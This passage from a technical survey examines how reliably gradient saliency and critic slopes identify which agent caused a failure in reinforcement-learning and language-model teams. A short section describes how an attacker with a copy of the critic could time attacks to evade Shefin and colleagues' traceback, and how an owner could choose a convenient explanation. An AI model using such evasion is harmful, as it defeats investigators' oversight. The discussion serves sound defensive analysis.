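One study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Two of these, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to predict returns and choose actions from the predictions. The others, A2C and PPO, learn a policy alongside the state-value function V. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so comparing scores alone would not reveal this difference.

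The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, whereas the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they changed the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels. None of the agents did noticeably worse, so the DQN agents are not simply fragile to any change of colour.

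This is good evidence that the saliency measured something the networks relied on. The DQN and QR-DQN results are also evidence about critics, because those networks predict returns. It is less clear whether the A2C and PPO results apply to critics, because Beylier and colleagues analyse a layer that the policy and the value function share.

The two pairs of algorithms differ in many ways besides their saliency, so the forty agents are closer to one comparison between two groups than to forty separate tests. The profiles also average over many images, so the result doesn't show that saliency is reliable in a single state.

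A second experiment used versions of Pong with an extra ball. In one version the extra ball earned no reward, and in another the agent earned a reward for hitting it. The researchers gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often chose the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Both the saliency and the choices could reflect which ball had earned rewards in training. Stronger evidence comes from the agents trained with a worthless extra ball, because that ball still received some saliency and the agents still sometimes went after it. The saliency matched these agents' behaviour but would have been a wrong guide to what earned points in the game.

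In the last experiment, a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on information about the arm's position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that these agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that moved by 10 cm. Those agents gave the buttons significantly more saliency, but their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between successful agents and largely unsuccessful ones. Moving the buttons for the agents trained on fixed positions would have tested the suspicion more directly.

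The Breakout result also suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way can avoid the worst case in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, at least for large, average differences between agents.

### An Atari console with known wiring

All the tests so far lack a complete account of how the system under study works, so they can check only some consequences of an explanation. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides a system whose workings are fully known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that a program can compute gradients through its processor, memory and graphics. Both of their versions matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tested.

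A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful derivatives. Maier and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which carries out the exact operation on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth substitute on the backward pass. For example, rounding 40.2 gives exactly 40 on the forward pass, but the backward pass uses a derivative of 1, as if rounding left the number unchanged. The program therefore produces exact images, but its gradients come from the substitutes.

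Their demonstration uses Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon left and right. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole-number column and a tiny change in the joystick signal can't move it. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. The gradient is calculated correctly, but it describes only changes too small to move the cannon, as do the zero slopes beside the reward interval in Na and Lee's task.

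To recover a useful gradient, the researchers let the cannon slide by fractions of a pixel on the backward pass. The gradient for a push to the right then falls entirely on the cannon. Tracing a rightward movement of the cannon back gives +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and 0 for up and down, which agrees with the known wiring.

This is a qualitative demonstration on one control in one scene. The researchers already knew that the column number was blocking the gradient and put the smooth substitute there, so the result doesn't show that an attribution method would have found an unknown connection. Maier and colleagues state that they don't rank attribution methods or study a learned agent, so the demonstration examines neither a policy nor a critic. Ranking methods against this known mechanism remains future work.

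Researchers could eventually use the emulator to test a critic's accuracy by returning to an exact state, changing the joystick input and comparing the change in reward with the critic's prediction. This test doesn't need surrogate gradients, which would be a poor substitute because the range over which they respond depends on how widely the researcher smooths the console's decisions. A critic's slope could therefore agree with the surrogate at one smoothing width and disagree at another.

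## Under what conditions can a ranking be trusted?

We can trust a ranking of two agents when the gap between their predicted effects is larger than the combined error the critic and the slopes could introduce. Given limits on the critic's value error and curvature, we can calculate how large that gap has to be.

### A sufficient condition

Suppose agent j's action moves by δj from its recorded value, or agent k's moves by δk, while everything else stays the same. Let ε be the largest value error across the recorded joint action and the two changed ones, and let Mj and Mk be upper limits on the size of the critic's second derivative along the two moves.

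By the Taylor bound given earlier, the product gjδj differs from the change that the critic predicts by at most Mjδj²/2. The critic's predicted change is a difference between two values, each wrong by up to ε, so it differs from the true change by at most 2ε. Agent j's true effect therefore lies within 2ε + Mjδj²/2 of gjδj, and the same reasoning applies to agent k. In the worst case, j's effect is smaller than predicted by the full margin and k's is larger by the full margin. Agent j's effect is therefore certain to be the larger if

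|gjδj| − |gkδk| > 4ε + (Mjδj² + Mkδk²)/2

In the two-agent example, suppose the critic's slopes equal the true slopes, 3 and 2, with ε = 0.01, M1 = 0 and M2 = 2. If both actions move by the same distance δ, the condition becomes δ > 0.04 + δ².

| Displacement δ | Gap between products | Allowance for value error | Allowance for curvature | Order guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | No |
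| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | No |

The order is guaranteed for displacements between about 0.04 and 0.96. The upper limit is close to +1, the displacement at which the two agents do equal harm and the true order changes. Below the lower limit, agent 1 still has the larger effect, but a value error of ε = 0.01 could account for the whole gap. If ε is 0.0625 or more, no displacement satisfies the condition.

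The limits Mj and Mk apply to the critic, so an investigator can examine them without knowing the true cost. They also protect against the faulty critic with the ripple, whose slopes of 3 and 7 put agent 2 first. The ripple raises M2 to 2,502, so the gap of 4δ would have to exceed 0.04 + 1,251δ², which it does not do for any δ.

A ReLU critic has no finite curvature bound M across a crease, because its slope jumps there. The investigator can instead evaluate the critic at the original and changed actions and subtract. This removes the curvature terms, so the gap between the two agents' differences only has to exceed 4ε for the ranking to be trusted. In the two-agent example, the differences reveal that agent 2 does more harm for upward shifts above about 1.04, which can't be seen from the slopes.

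The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example where the agents would normally have chosen −0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.2. The condition fails because the gap of 0.05 equals 0.04 + 0.01 rather than exceeding it. The ranking is still correct, since agent 2's true effect of 0.19 is the larger.

### Estimating the value error

Investigators seldom know ε for a failure episode, because the log contains only one return for the recorded actions, which partly reflects chance, and none for the alternatives. A low training loss isn't a substitute for knowing ε, because small errors can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a persistent one-step error of 0.01 can accumulate to a value error of 1.

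Held-out returns give a better estimate of value error. Engineers run episodes that the critic wasn't trained on and compare the observed return from each step with the critic's prediction. The difference combines value error with the noise in the return. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a value error of 1 raises the mean squared difference only from 25 to 26.

A simulator that can restart from the same state and joint action allows a cleaner estimate. The engineer runs each case twice with independent randomness, obtains returns R and R′, and averages

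(R − Q̂)(R′ − Q̂)

over many cases. The noise in the two returns is independent, so it averages out and leaves the mean squared value error. With a return noise of 5, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.25. That is enough to detect a typical value error of 0.7, but nowhere near enough to confirm one of 0.01. The ε in the two-agent example is realistic only if returns are nearly deterministic.

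The condition also depends on the largest error at three particular points, but this estimate is an average. The held-out episodes should therefore include injected faults and changed actions like the ones under comparison. If the noise is low enough to measure errors case by case, a high percentile of those errors is a safer choice for ε than their average. Even then, a new kind of failure may produce larger errors than any in the held-out episodes.

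### Eight checks

Without firm values for ε and M, an investigator can still look for signs that a ranking is unreliable.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply slopes by real displacements | Steep slopes for actions that hardly moved | Curvature and errors in the slopes |
| Compare with finite differences on the critic | Ripples, strong curvature and flat spots | Errors in the critic's values |
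| Smooth over a stated radius | Ripples much finer than the radius | Broader errors |
| Recompute in other action units | Scores that depend on an arbitrary unit | Errors in the critic |
| Test whether the points lie within the support | Extrapolation | Missing variables and errors inside the support |
| Fit several critics and keep the orderings they share | Orderings that depend on chance in training | Gaps in the data that affect every critic |
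| Test whether the gap exceeds sampling noise | Orderings based on too few draws or runs | Systematic errors |
| Replay the top candidates | Wrong predictions by the critic for those candidates | Agents that the ranking placed too low |

Sarpong and Commey show with an example why the first check isn't enough without the second. The function 1 − e^(−5x) has a slope of 0.034 at x = 1. Multiplying that slope by the distance back to x = 0 predicts a change of 0.034, but the actual change is 0.993.

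Changing units is a useful check even for scores that shouldn't depend on them, such as the product of slope and displacement. If a linear change, such as degrees to radians, alters the product, the program probably contains an error. A nonlinear change, such as tanh, normally alters it slightly. If it alters the product a lot, the displacement is too big for the slope to predict its effect.

The bound described earlier gives the trade-off between value error and curvature in smoothing. If the ranking of the agents changes with the smoothing radius, an investigator should report the rankings at several radii.

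### Do the changed actions lie within the support?

A support test must check the changed joint actions as well as the recorded one. In the earlier logs with a2 ≈ 1 + a1, the standard deviation of a2 − 1 − a1 was 0.14. Moving either action alone by 0.28 takes the team two standard deviations from its usual pattern. If ε = 0.01 holds only up to that distance, the guaranteed range shrinks from 0.04–0.96 to about 0.04–0.28.

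In a real system, the investigator can use the state and all the actions to measure how far each of the three points is from the nearest logged steps, and compare that with the typical distance between logged steps. These distances depend on the units and become less informative as the number of agents and sensors grows.

Madsen and colleagues include a similar requirement in their 2026 definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

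- Agreement: its scores predict the effects of those interventions on the model's output to within ξ.
- Validity: the model was trained on the changed inputs or explicitly regularised for them.

For a ranking of agents, the intervention is a change in one agent's action. When agent 2's action shifts by 0.1, the change in the critic's output predicted from the slope is 0.2. The actual change is 0.21, so agreement holds with ξ = 0.01. For a shift of 1, the prediction is off by 1, so agreement would require ξ = 1. Madsen and colleagues fault gradient methods on agreement because the error can grow in this way with larger shifts.

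Their definition concerns faithfulness to the model. A critic that doesn't take the floor's condition as an input could satisfy both requirements and still attribute the loss in return caused by rough floors to agent 2. The sufficient condition is stricter because ε measures the critic against the true expected return.

### Orderings that several critics share

Many different critics may predict returns about equally well. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose keeping a statement such as "input j matters more than input k" only if it holds for every model whose loss is below a chosen tolerance. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of inputs are ranked and others are not. They also leave out any input whose score is positive in some of these models and negative in others.

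In one example, five neural networks were trained on 1,000 points with four inputs. The true function treats the first two inputs symmetrically and ignores the fourth. At a point where all the inputs were equal, four of the five networks ranked the second input above the first. Averaging the networks' scores or their ranks also put the second input above the first, although the two were equally important. The network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error. The partial order does not rank the first two inputs against each other, places both above the third, and omits the fourth.

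Laberge and colleagues can check every sufficiently good model exactly for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. Their formula for additive models shows how demanding the requirement is for a locally linear critic. If the two agents' actions vary with standard deviation σa and correlation ρ, and the best-fitting slopes differ by d, all critics agree on the order only if the tolerance allows a mean squared error above the best by less than

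d² σa² (1 − ρ)/2

With d = 1, σa = 0.1 and independent actions, this limit is 0.005. If the return noise is 5, the best critic's mean squared error is about 25, so critics with an error only 0.02% higher can disagree about which agent ranks first. If the actions have a correlation of 0.99, the limit falls to 0.00005. If they always move together, the limit is zero and the agents are correctly treated as incomparable.

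The choice of tolerance determines how much of the ranking remains. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of statements that remain against the tolerance and choose a bend in the curve, because they want their statements to hold at a slightly higher tolerance too. In an example on house prices, they also removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair, because competing models might rely on different features in the pair. An investigator can't remove one of two agents that act together, because the question is which of them had the influence.

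### Why agreement among critics is not proof

For neural networks, an investigator has to settle for training a few critics from different random starting weights. Laberge and colleagues warn that such an ensemble may understate how much good models can differ. Critics trained on data with the same gap may all fill it in the same arbitrary way.

Suppose the logs always have a2 = 1 + a1 and record agent 2's action as u = 2a2. As calculated earlier, a small penalty on the slopes gives a locally linear critic slopes of 1 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, per unit of the original actions. Fifty critics trained this way would all rank agent 2 first, although the true slopes are 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Training each critic on a different part of the logs wouldn't help, because a2 = 1 + a1 in every part.

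Research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from fixed logs, has found that ensembles of critics vary too little. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble whose members learned from separate parts of a dataset. In practice, the critics differed so little that their disagreement understated the uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) examined action gradients using logs from a simulated hopping robot. The more closely the critics' gradients aligned, the worse the learned policy performed. The paper explains this with a first-order Taylor approximation. If the critics assign similar values to a logged action and have similar gradients there, they also assign similar values to nearby actions that the logs don't contain, whatever the true returns are.

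The paper's remedy is to diversify the gradients within the ensemble. This could make the ensemble's value estimates more conservative for unfamiliar actions, but it makes disagreement about slopes harder to interpret, because some of that disagreement comes from the training method instead of the data.

Attribution methods can agree with one another without accurately ranking features by their effect on a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) ranked 116 features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by their importance for judging whether a film review was positive. The rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. When the researchers changed each feature and measured the effect on the language model, the rankings' correlations with the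 size of that effect were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with its direction were between −0.16 and −0.03.

Part of this difference may arise because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the measured effects were changes in the language model's own output. But a critic and its environment are also separate systems, so several scores computed from one critic can agree with each other without matching what happens in the environment.

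### Does the gap exceed sampling noise?

Smoothed slopes, sampled Shapley values, averages over episodes and replay results have sampling noise, but the slope of one critic in one state does not, because repeating the calculation gives the same number. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top places in a ranking are likely to be correct despite this noise. They assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and approximately normal, with known variances.

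When the second-ranked score is the strongest challenger, their test at the 5% level confirms first place if

(first score − second score) / √(s1² + s2²) > 1.96

where s1 and s2 are the standard errors. If first place passes, the investigator tests second place against the scores below it, and continues until a test fails. The method doesn't require a separate correction for the number of pairs, so it confirms more places than an earlier method that does.

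Consider smoothed slopes in the two-agent example. If both actions receive random shifts and the critic is nearly linear over the smoothing radius, a single draw has a variance of 22 for agent 1's slope and 17 for agent 2's. With 100 separate draws for each agent, the standard errors are 0.47 and 0.41. The gap of 1 is then only 1.6 standard errors, so the test doesn't confirm that agent 1 comes first. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for the required number of draws gives

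(1.96/1)² × (22 + 17) ≈ 150 for each agent.

An investigator shouldn't keep adding draws until the test passes, because each attempt is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. One is to use a sequential test, which remains valid however often the investigator checks the results. The other is to discard the draws for the two scores in question and collect a new sample of the calculated size.

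The basic test was evaluated on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with each calculation repeated 50 times for 30 inputs. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level. On a credit risk dataset, the test at the 5% level couldn't confirm even the most important feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Sampling alone can therefore make rankings unstable, even when the model itself is not in doubt.

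The test can't detect an error in the critic. If the training data can't separate the agents and the critic has learned slopes of 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 2, the test will, with enough draws, rank agent 2 first with high confidence.

### What do the checks cost?

The next table compares the computation needed for n agents over T time steps. It assumes one alternative action for each agent at each step and, except in the third row, one critic for the whole team. R is the number of times each replay is repeated. By the same formula, distinguishing two outcomes that differ by 1 takes about 192 runs of each if returns have a standard deviation of 5, so the table uses R = 200.

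| Method | Amount of computation | For n = 5 and T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | T backward passes | 50 |
| Finite differences on the critic | (n + 1)T evaluations | 300 |
| Directional curvature for every pair, with separate critics | n(n − 1)T Hessian products | 1,000 |
| Smoothed slopes, 150 draws shared by all agents | 151T evaluations | 7,550 |
| Replay of every agent at every step | (n + 1)TR runs | 60,000 |
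| Replay of three candidates at one step | 4R runs | 800 |

The replay figures include unaltered runs for comparison. Each replay has to simulate the rest of the episode, so the total number of simulated steps grows with the square of T. For five agents and fifty steps, replaying everything takes about 1.5 million simulated steps. Fitting several critics multiplies the computation in the first four rows and adds the computation needed to train the critics. Shefin and colleagues need curvature only for the short window before an alarm, so their traceback takes less computation than the full figure.

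For a team of five, gradients save little time over finite differences, because 300 evaluations of a small network are quick. The saving grows with the size of the team, and for 1,000 agents one backward pass replaces 1,001 evaluations at each step. If the simulator is deterministic, each alternative needs one run, so replaying every agent at every step takes only 300 runs for the team of five. That may take less compute than fitting a probe critic, in which case the investigator has little reason to rely on gradients.

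When replaying every agent is impractical, the investigator can use the gradients to choose a few candidates for critic queries and replays. The investigator should also replay some low-ranked agents chosen at random, to check whether the ranking missed an important one. Agents that failed by doing nothing may deserve particular attention. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing a sentiment to a sentence, the attributions identified the affected features with a score of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. When they removed a sentiment word, the score was only 0.52. It is not known whether critic gradients have the same weakness.

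### Reporting the conditions

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers much of what a reader needs to judge a ranking. Three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference point. Four describe how the method changes the inputs, its path or sampling design, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximations, including random seeds and uncertainty. The last three cover the evidence, which consists of sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known causes of failure. They present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

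The checklist is for explaining a model's predictions, so it has no separate item for whether those predictions are accurate. A report on a critic should add the estimated value error and the episodes used to estimate it, the policies the critic evaluates, and the distance of each changed joint action from the training data. For the two-agent example with correlated logs, the result could then read: "Agent 1 has the larger effect for equal changes of 0.04 to 0.28 in either action, if the value error is at most 0.01. We make no claim about larger changes."

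## What can a ranking establish in a failure investigation?

A ranking from a critic's gradients directly helps an investigator only with deciding where to look. It can't by itself establish what caused a failure or who is to blame.

### Four questions about one failure

Suppose the team in the two-agent example fails whenever its cost, 3a1 + a2², exceeds 0.5. Agent 1 followed its policy and stayed at a1 = 0. Agent 2's policy chose a2 = 0, but its motor jammed at 1, which raised the cost to 1 and made the team fail. The gradient ranking still puts agent 1 first, because the cost has a slope of 3 in a1 and 2 in a2.

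| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent deviated first? | Agent 2 | Each policy's choice, compared with the recorded action |
| What caused the failure? | The jam, because the cost would otherwise have been 0 | A replay without the fault |
| What would have prevented it? | Lowering a1 by more than 0.17, or a2 by more than 0.29 | The cost at other actions, which slopes approximate |
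| Who answers for it? | Perhaps someone who ignored a warning about the motor | Maintenance records, warnings and job duties |

The slopes are most useful for prevention. Based on them, cutting the cost by 0.5 would require agent 1 to move by 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 or agent 2 to move by 0.5/2 = 0.25, and only agent 2's estimate is slightly too small. Agent 1 ranks first because it could have prevented the failure with the smallest correction, although it did nothing wrong. An engineer might therefore redesign agent 1 to compensate for its teammate's faults, but a court that treated the ranking as a finding of fault would blame the wrong agent.

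As in the drone example, gradients do not establish what caused a failure or who is responsible for it. When a team has too many agents to replay, investigators can still use gradients to choose which ones to test first.

### One episode, possibly several sources

A method that is often wrong about single failures can still be right about many failures taken together. Suppose one of five agents causes 60 of 100 failures and the others cause 10 each, and that a method picks the right agent half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four. It would pick the worst agent 35 times and each of the others about 16 times. An engineer would learn which agent to improve first, but half of the individual findings would be wrong.

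Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three methods for identifying which agent caused a failure in a team of language models (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). All three correctly identified the agent most often at fault in one system, but the best method's accuracy on individual failures was only 53.5%. An accident investigation usually concerns one failure, so accuracy over many failures gives it little support.

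The method for finding Patient-0 assumes a single source, so it identifies only one agent even if two failed independently. Replays that correct only one agent at a time can also give wrong results. In the doorway example, they would clear both robots.

### When an interested party owns the critic

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own system are in a cooperative setting, because they all want to find the fault. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan is in an adversarial setting, because it wants an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. A failure investigation can start out cooperative and become adversarial, for example when the company that owns the critic, the logs and the simulator faces a claim for damages.

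Bordt and colleagues argue that such a party can choose a convenient explanation without lying, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. The party can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, one of many equally accurate models, and the reference data. They illustrate these choices on small tabular datasets:

- For the same person and the same model, SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactual examples gave the largest score to the ninth.
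- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case on which they agreed.
- For a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

The owner of a critic has similar choices, although none of these examples involves a critic. In the two-agent example, the maker of agent 1 could rank agent 2 first by measuring each action in standard deviations, as in the earlier comparison of metrics, and every number in its report would be correct.

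Bordt and colleagues also argue that an outside examiner has little use for the owner's explanations. She can check that they match the model only if she can query it, and in that case she can test its decisions directly. Access to the source code and training data would let her repeat the owner's calculation, but she still wouldn't know which of several reasonable methods was correct. They acknowledge that some researchers think such access could be enough to assess many legal requirements.

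Two replies to this argument apply to critics. First, a failure investigation can have an outside standard. A simulator can show whether the team would still have failed had agent 2 acted differently, whereas no experiment can find the one true reason for a loan refusal. Second, direct tests can require a lot of computation. An examiner who can replay only 50 of 1,000 agents benefits from a list of candidates, provided she computes it herself. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and say the important thing is that the examiner designs them.

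The parties could also agree on the score, units and thresholds before anyone computes a ranking, and the examiner could train her own critic. Both steps would reduce the owner's freedom to choose a result. But if the owner selected the logs, the examiner's critic could have the same gaps as the owner's.

### An attacker who knows the method

The traceback of Shefin and colleagues excludes an agent at every step where its directional curvature D is zero or negative, however strangely the agent behaves. An attacker with a copy of the critic could compute D and attack only at those steps. Shefin and colleagues' paired experiment suggests that this restriction would barely reduce the damage, because moments with high G and positive D were poor predictors of lost reward. The attacks in their experiments were not designed to evade the traceback, so the reported accuracy doesn't cover this case.

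An attacker who can retrain the critic has even more freedom, since two critics can agree on all the recorded data and still have very different gradients. Comparing each executed action with the one its policy would have chosen avoids both problems, because it doesn't use the critic. But it requires policies and logs that the attacker couldn't alter.

### Attribution in teams of language models

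Teams of language models usually have no joint critic that an investigator can differentiate. Their actions are messages and tool calls, which can't change by a small amount. Researchers have therefore relied on other kinds of evidence.

The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failures of 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other system is hand-crafted and accounts for 58 of the failures, with logs of 5 to 130 steps. The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

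Three experts supplied the correct answers for Who&When by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the annotations, and they discussed these until they agreed. They didn't rerun the episodes with the corrections, so accuracy on Who&When measures agreement with expert judgement.

The definition also depends on what is assumed to happen after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive even if the team recovered from it and failed because of a later one. *AgenTracer* instead defines the rest of the episode as a fresh simulation, in which the later mistake could happen again.

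*AgenTracer* trains a small language model to find decisive errors, using more than 2,000 labelled failures. Some labels come from fault injection, which corrupts one step of a successful run and keeps the altered run if it fails. The others come from counterfactual replay. An analyser model that has seen the correct answer proposes a correction for each step in turn, and the system reruns the rest of the episode. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error.

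Replaying a run with a correction is stronger evidence than reading its log, but the published algorithm runs each correction only once, and language models can succeed by chance. If a rerun succeeds by chance 15% of the time, a search that tests ten harmless steps before the real error has about an 80% chance of stopping too early. The analyser also has access to the answer, so its correction could make a run succeed even at a step that contained no mistake, although it is instructed not to reveal the full solution.

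That 15% is plausible. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 15.4% without any repair for 50 episodes that had originally failed, presumably from rerunning them. Its method infers a causal graph from the log and estimates how much the outcome would improve if each step had gone well. When a language model used the resulting diagnosis to repair the episodes, the success rate rose to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random changes. This is direct evidence that the diagnoses were useful. A fairer control would have had the same model repair a randomly chosen step, to separate the benefit of finding the right step from that of a competent repair.

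The method's rationale is less convincing. The method reverses the data-flow arrows so that they point from cause to effect. But in the paper's own example, agent A causes agent B to fail by sending it bad data, so the original arrow from A to B already points from cause to effect.

The table gives the share of failures in which each method identified the same step as the experts. The methods didn't have the correct answer to the task, except possibly in the figures from Ma and colleagues, who don't specify whether they did. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from *AgenTracer*.

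| Method | Hand-crafted system | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, best of three procedures | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | 18.2% | 36.2% |

The hand-crafted set has only 58 failures, and AgenTracer leads Claude Sonnet 4 on it by one. The comparison with Ma and colleagues may also mix results from different test sets. They set aside 10% of the data for testing, about 18 failures, but their baseline figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained on the whole benchmark.

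Accuracy is higher for agents than for steps. AgenTracer finds the right agent in about 64% of failures in both groups. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times. In tests with a small model on the hand-crafted logs, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many predictions that were more than 30 steps away from the right step.

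*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces how errors spread through a log, selects up to four candidates, and uses a language model to judge whether repairing each would have prevented the failure. It reports step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on the hand-crafted system, a difference of two failures, and 4.40 points above it on the generated ones. The method doesn't rerun anything, and it settles close cases with rules about responsibility, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. These rules may help it agree with the experts without showing what would have happened after a repair.

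The closest equivalent to a critic is the "progress advantage" of Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. It compares a model trained by reinforcement learning with the reference model that training started from:

A(s, a) = β log [ π(a | s) / πref(a | s) ]

Here π and πref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an action, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If training raised an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its score is β log 4 ≈ 1.39β. If training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the score is about −1.39β. Oh and colleagues prove that the score equals the action's advantage if the trained model is exactly optimal for the penalised objective. They attribute a failure to the step with the lowest score.

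They report that the method rivals AgenTracer on the hand-crafted logs without training for the task. But they concede that the assumption of near-optimality is "barely falsifiable" for public models, whose full training details are usually unknown. They also remove the beginning of logs longer than 16,384 tokens, so the method can't select an early mistake in those logs. Like a critic's slope, the score comes from a learned model, and investigators still need to test it by changing the action and seeing what happens.

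Reinforcement-learning teams often have an advantage here because their simulators can return to an earlier state. For language models that use outside tools, an investigator first has to record or imitate the tools' responses. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that records tool calls and can alter the responses, so engineers can see how an agent handles a chosen fault.

### What a report should record

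Another investigator should be able to recompute a gradient-based ranking, vary the choices behind it and repeat the replays. To do this, they need access to the critic and the simulator, as well as the following records.

| What to record | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| The critic's exact version, training data and rewards, and the policies it evaluates | Whether the slopes are reproducible and the failure lies within the support |
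| Each action's units and limits, and whether the derivative is taken before or after any squashing | Whether the ranking depends on the coordinates |
| The score formula and the code that computes it | Whether the two agree |
| The time window and thresholds, and when the investigators chose them | Whether nearby values give a different answer |
| Rankings from other critics, units and methods, including those that disagree | Which parts of the ranking survive reasonable changes |
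| Every replay, with the changed actions, number of runs, random seeds and outcomes | Whether the nominated agent made a difference |

For the jammed motor, the report would state that agent 1 ranks first by slope in the original units, that agent 2 ranks first by slope when actions are measured in standard deviations, and that a replay with a2 = 0 lowers the cost from 1 to 0. It should also include replays that showed no effect. If chance affects the outcome, someone who ran many replays for each candidate and reported only those that lowered the cost could make almost any agent look responsible.
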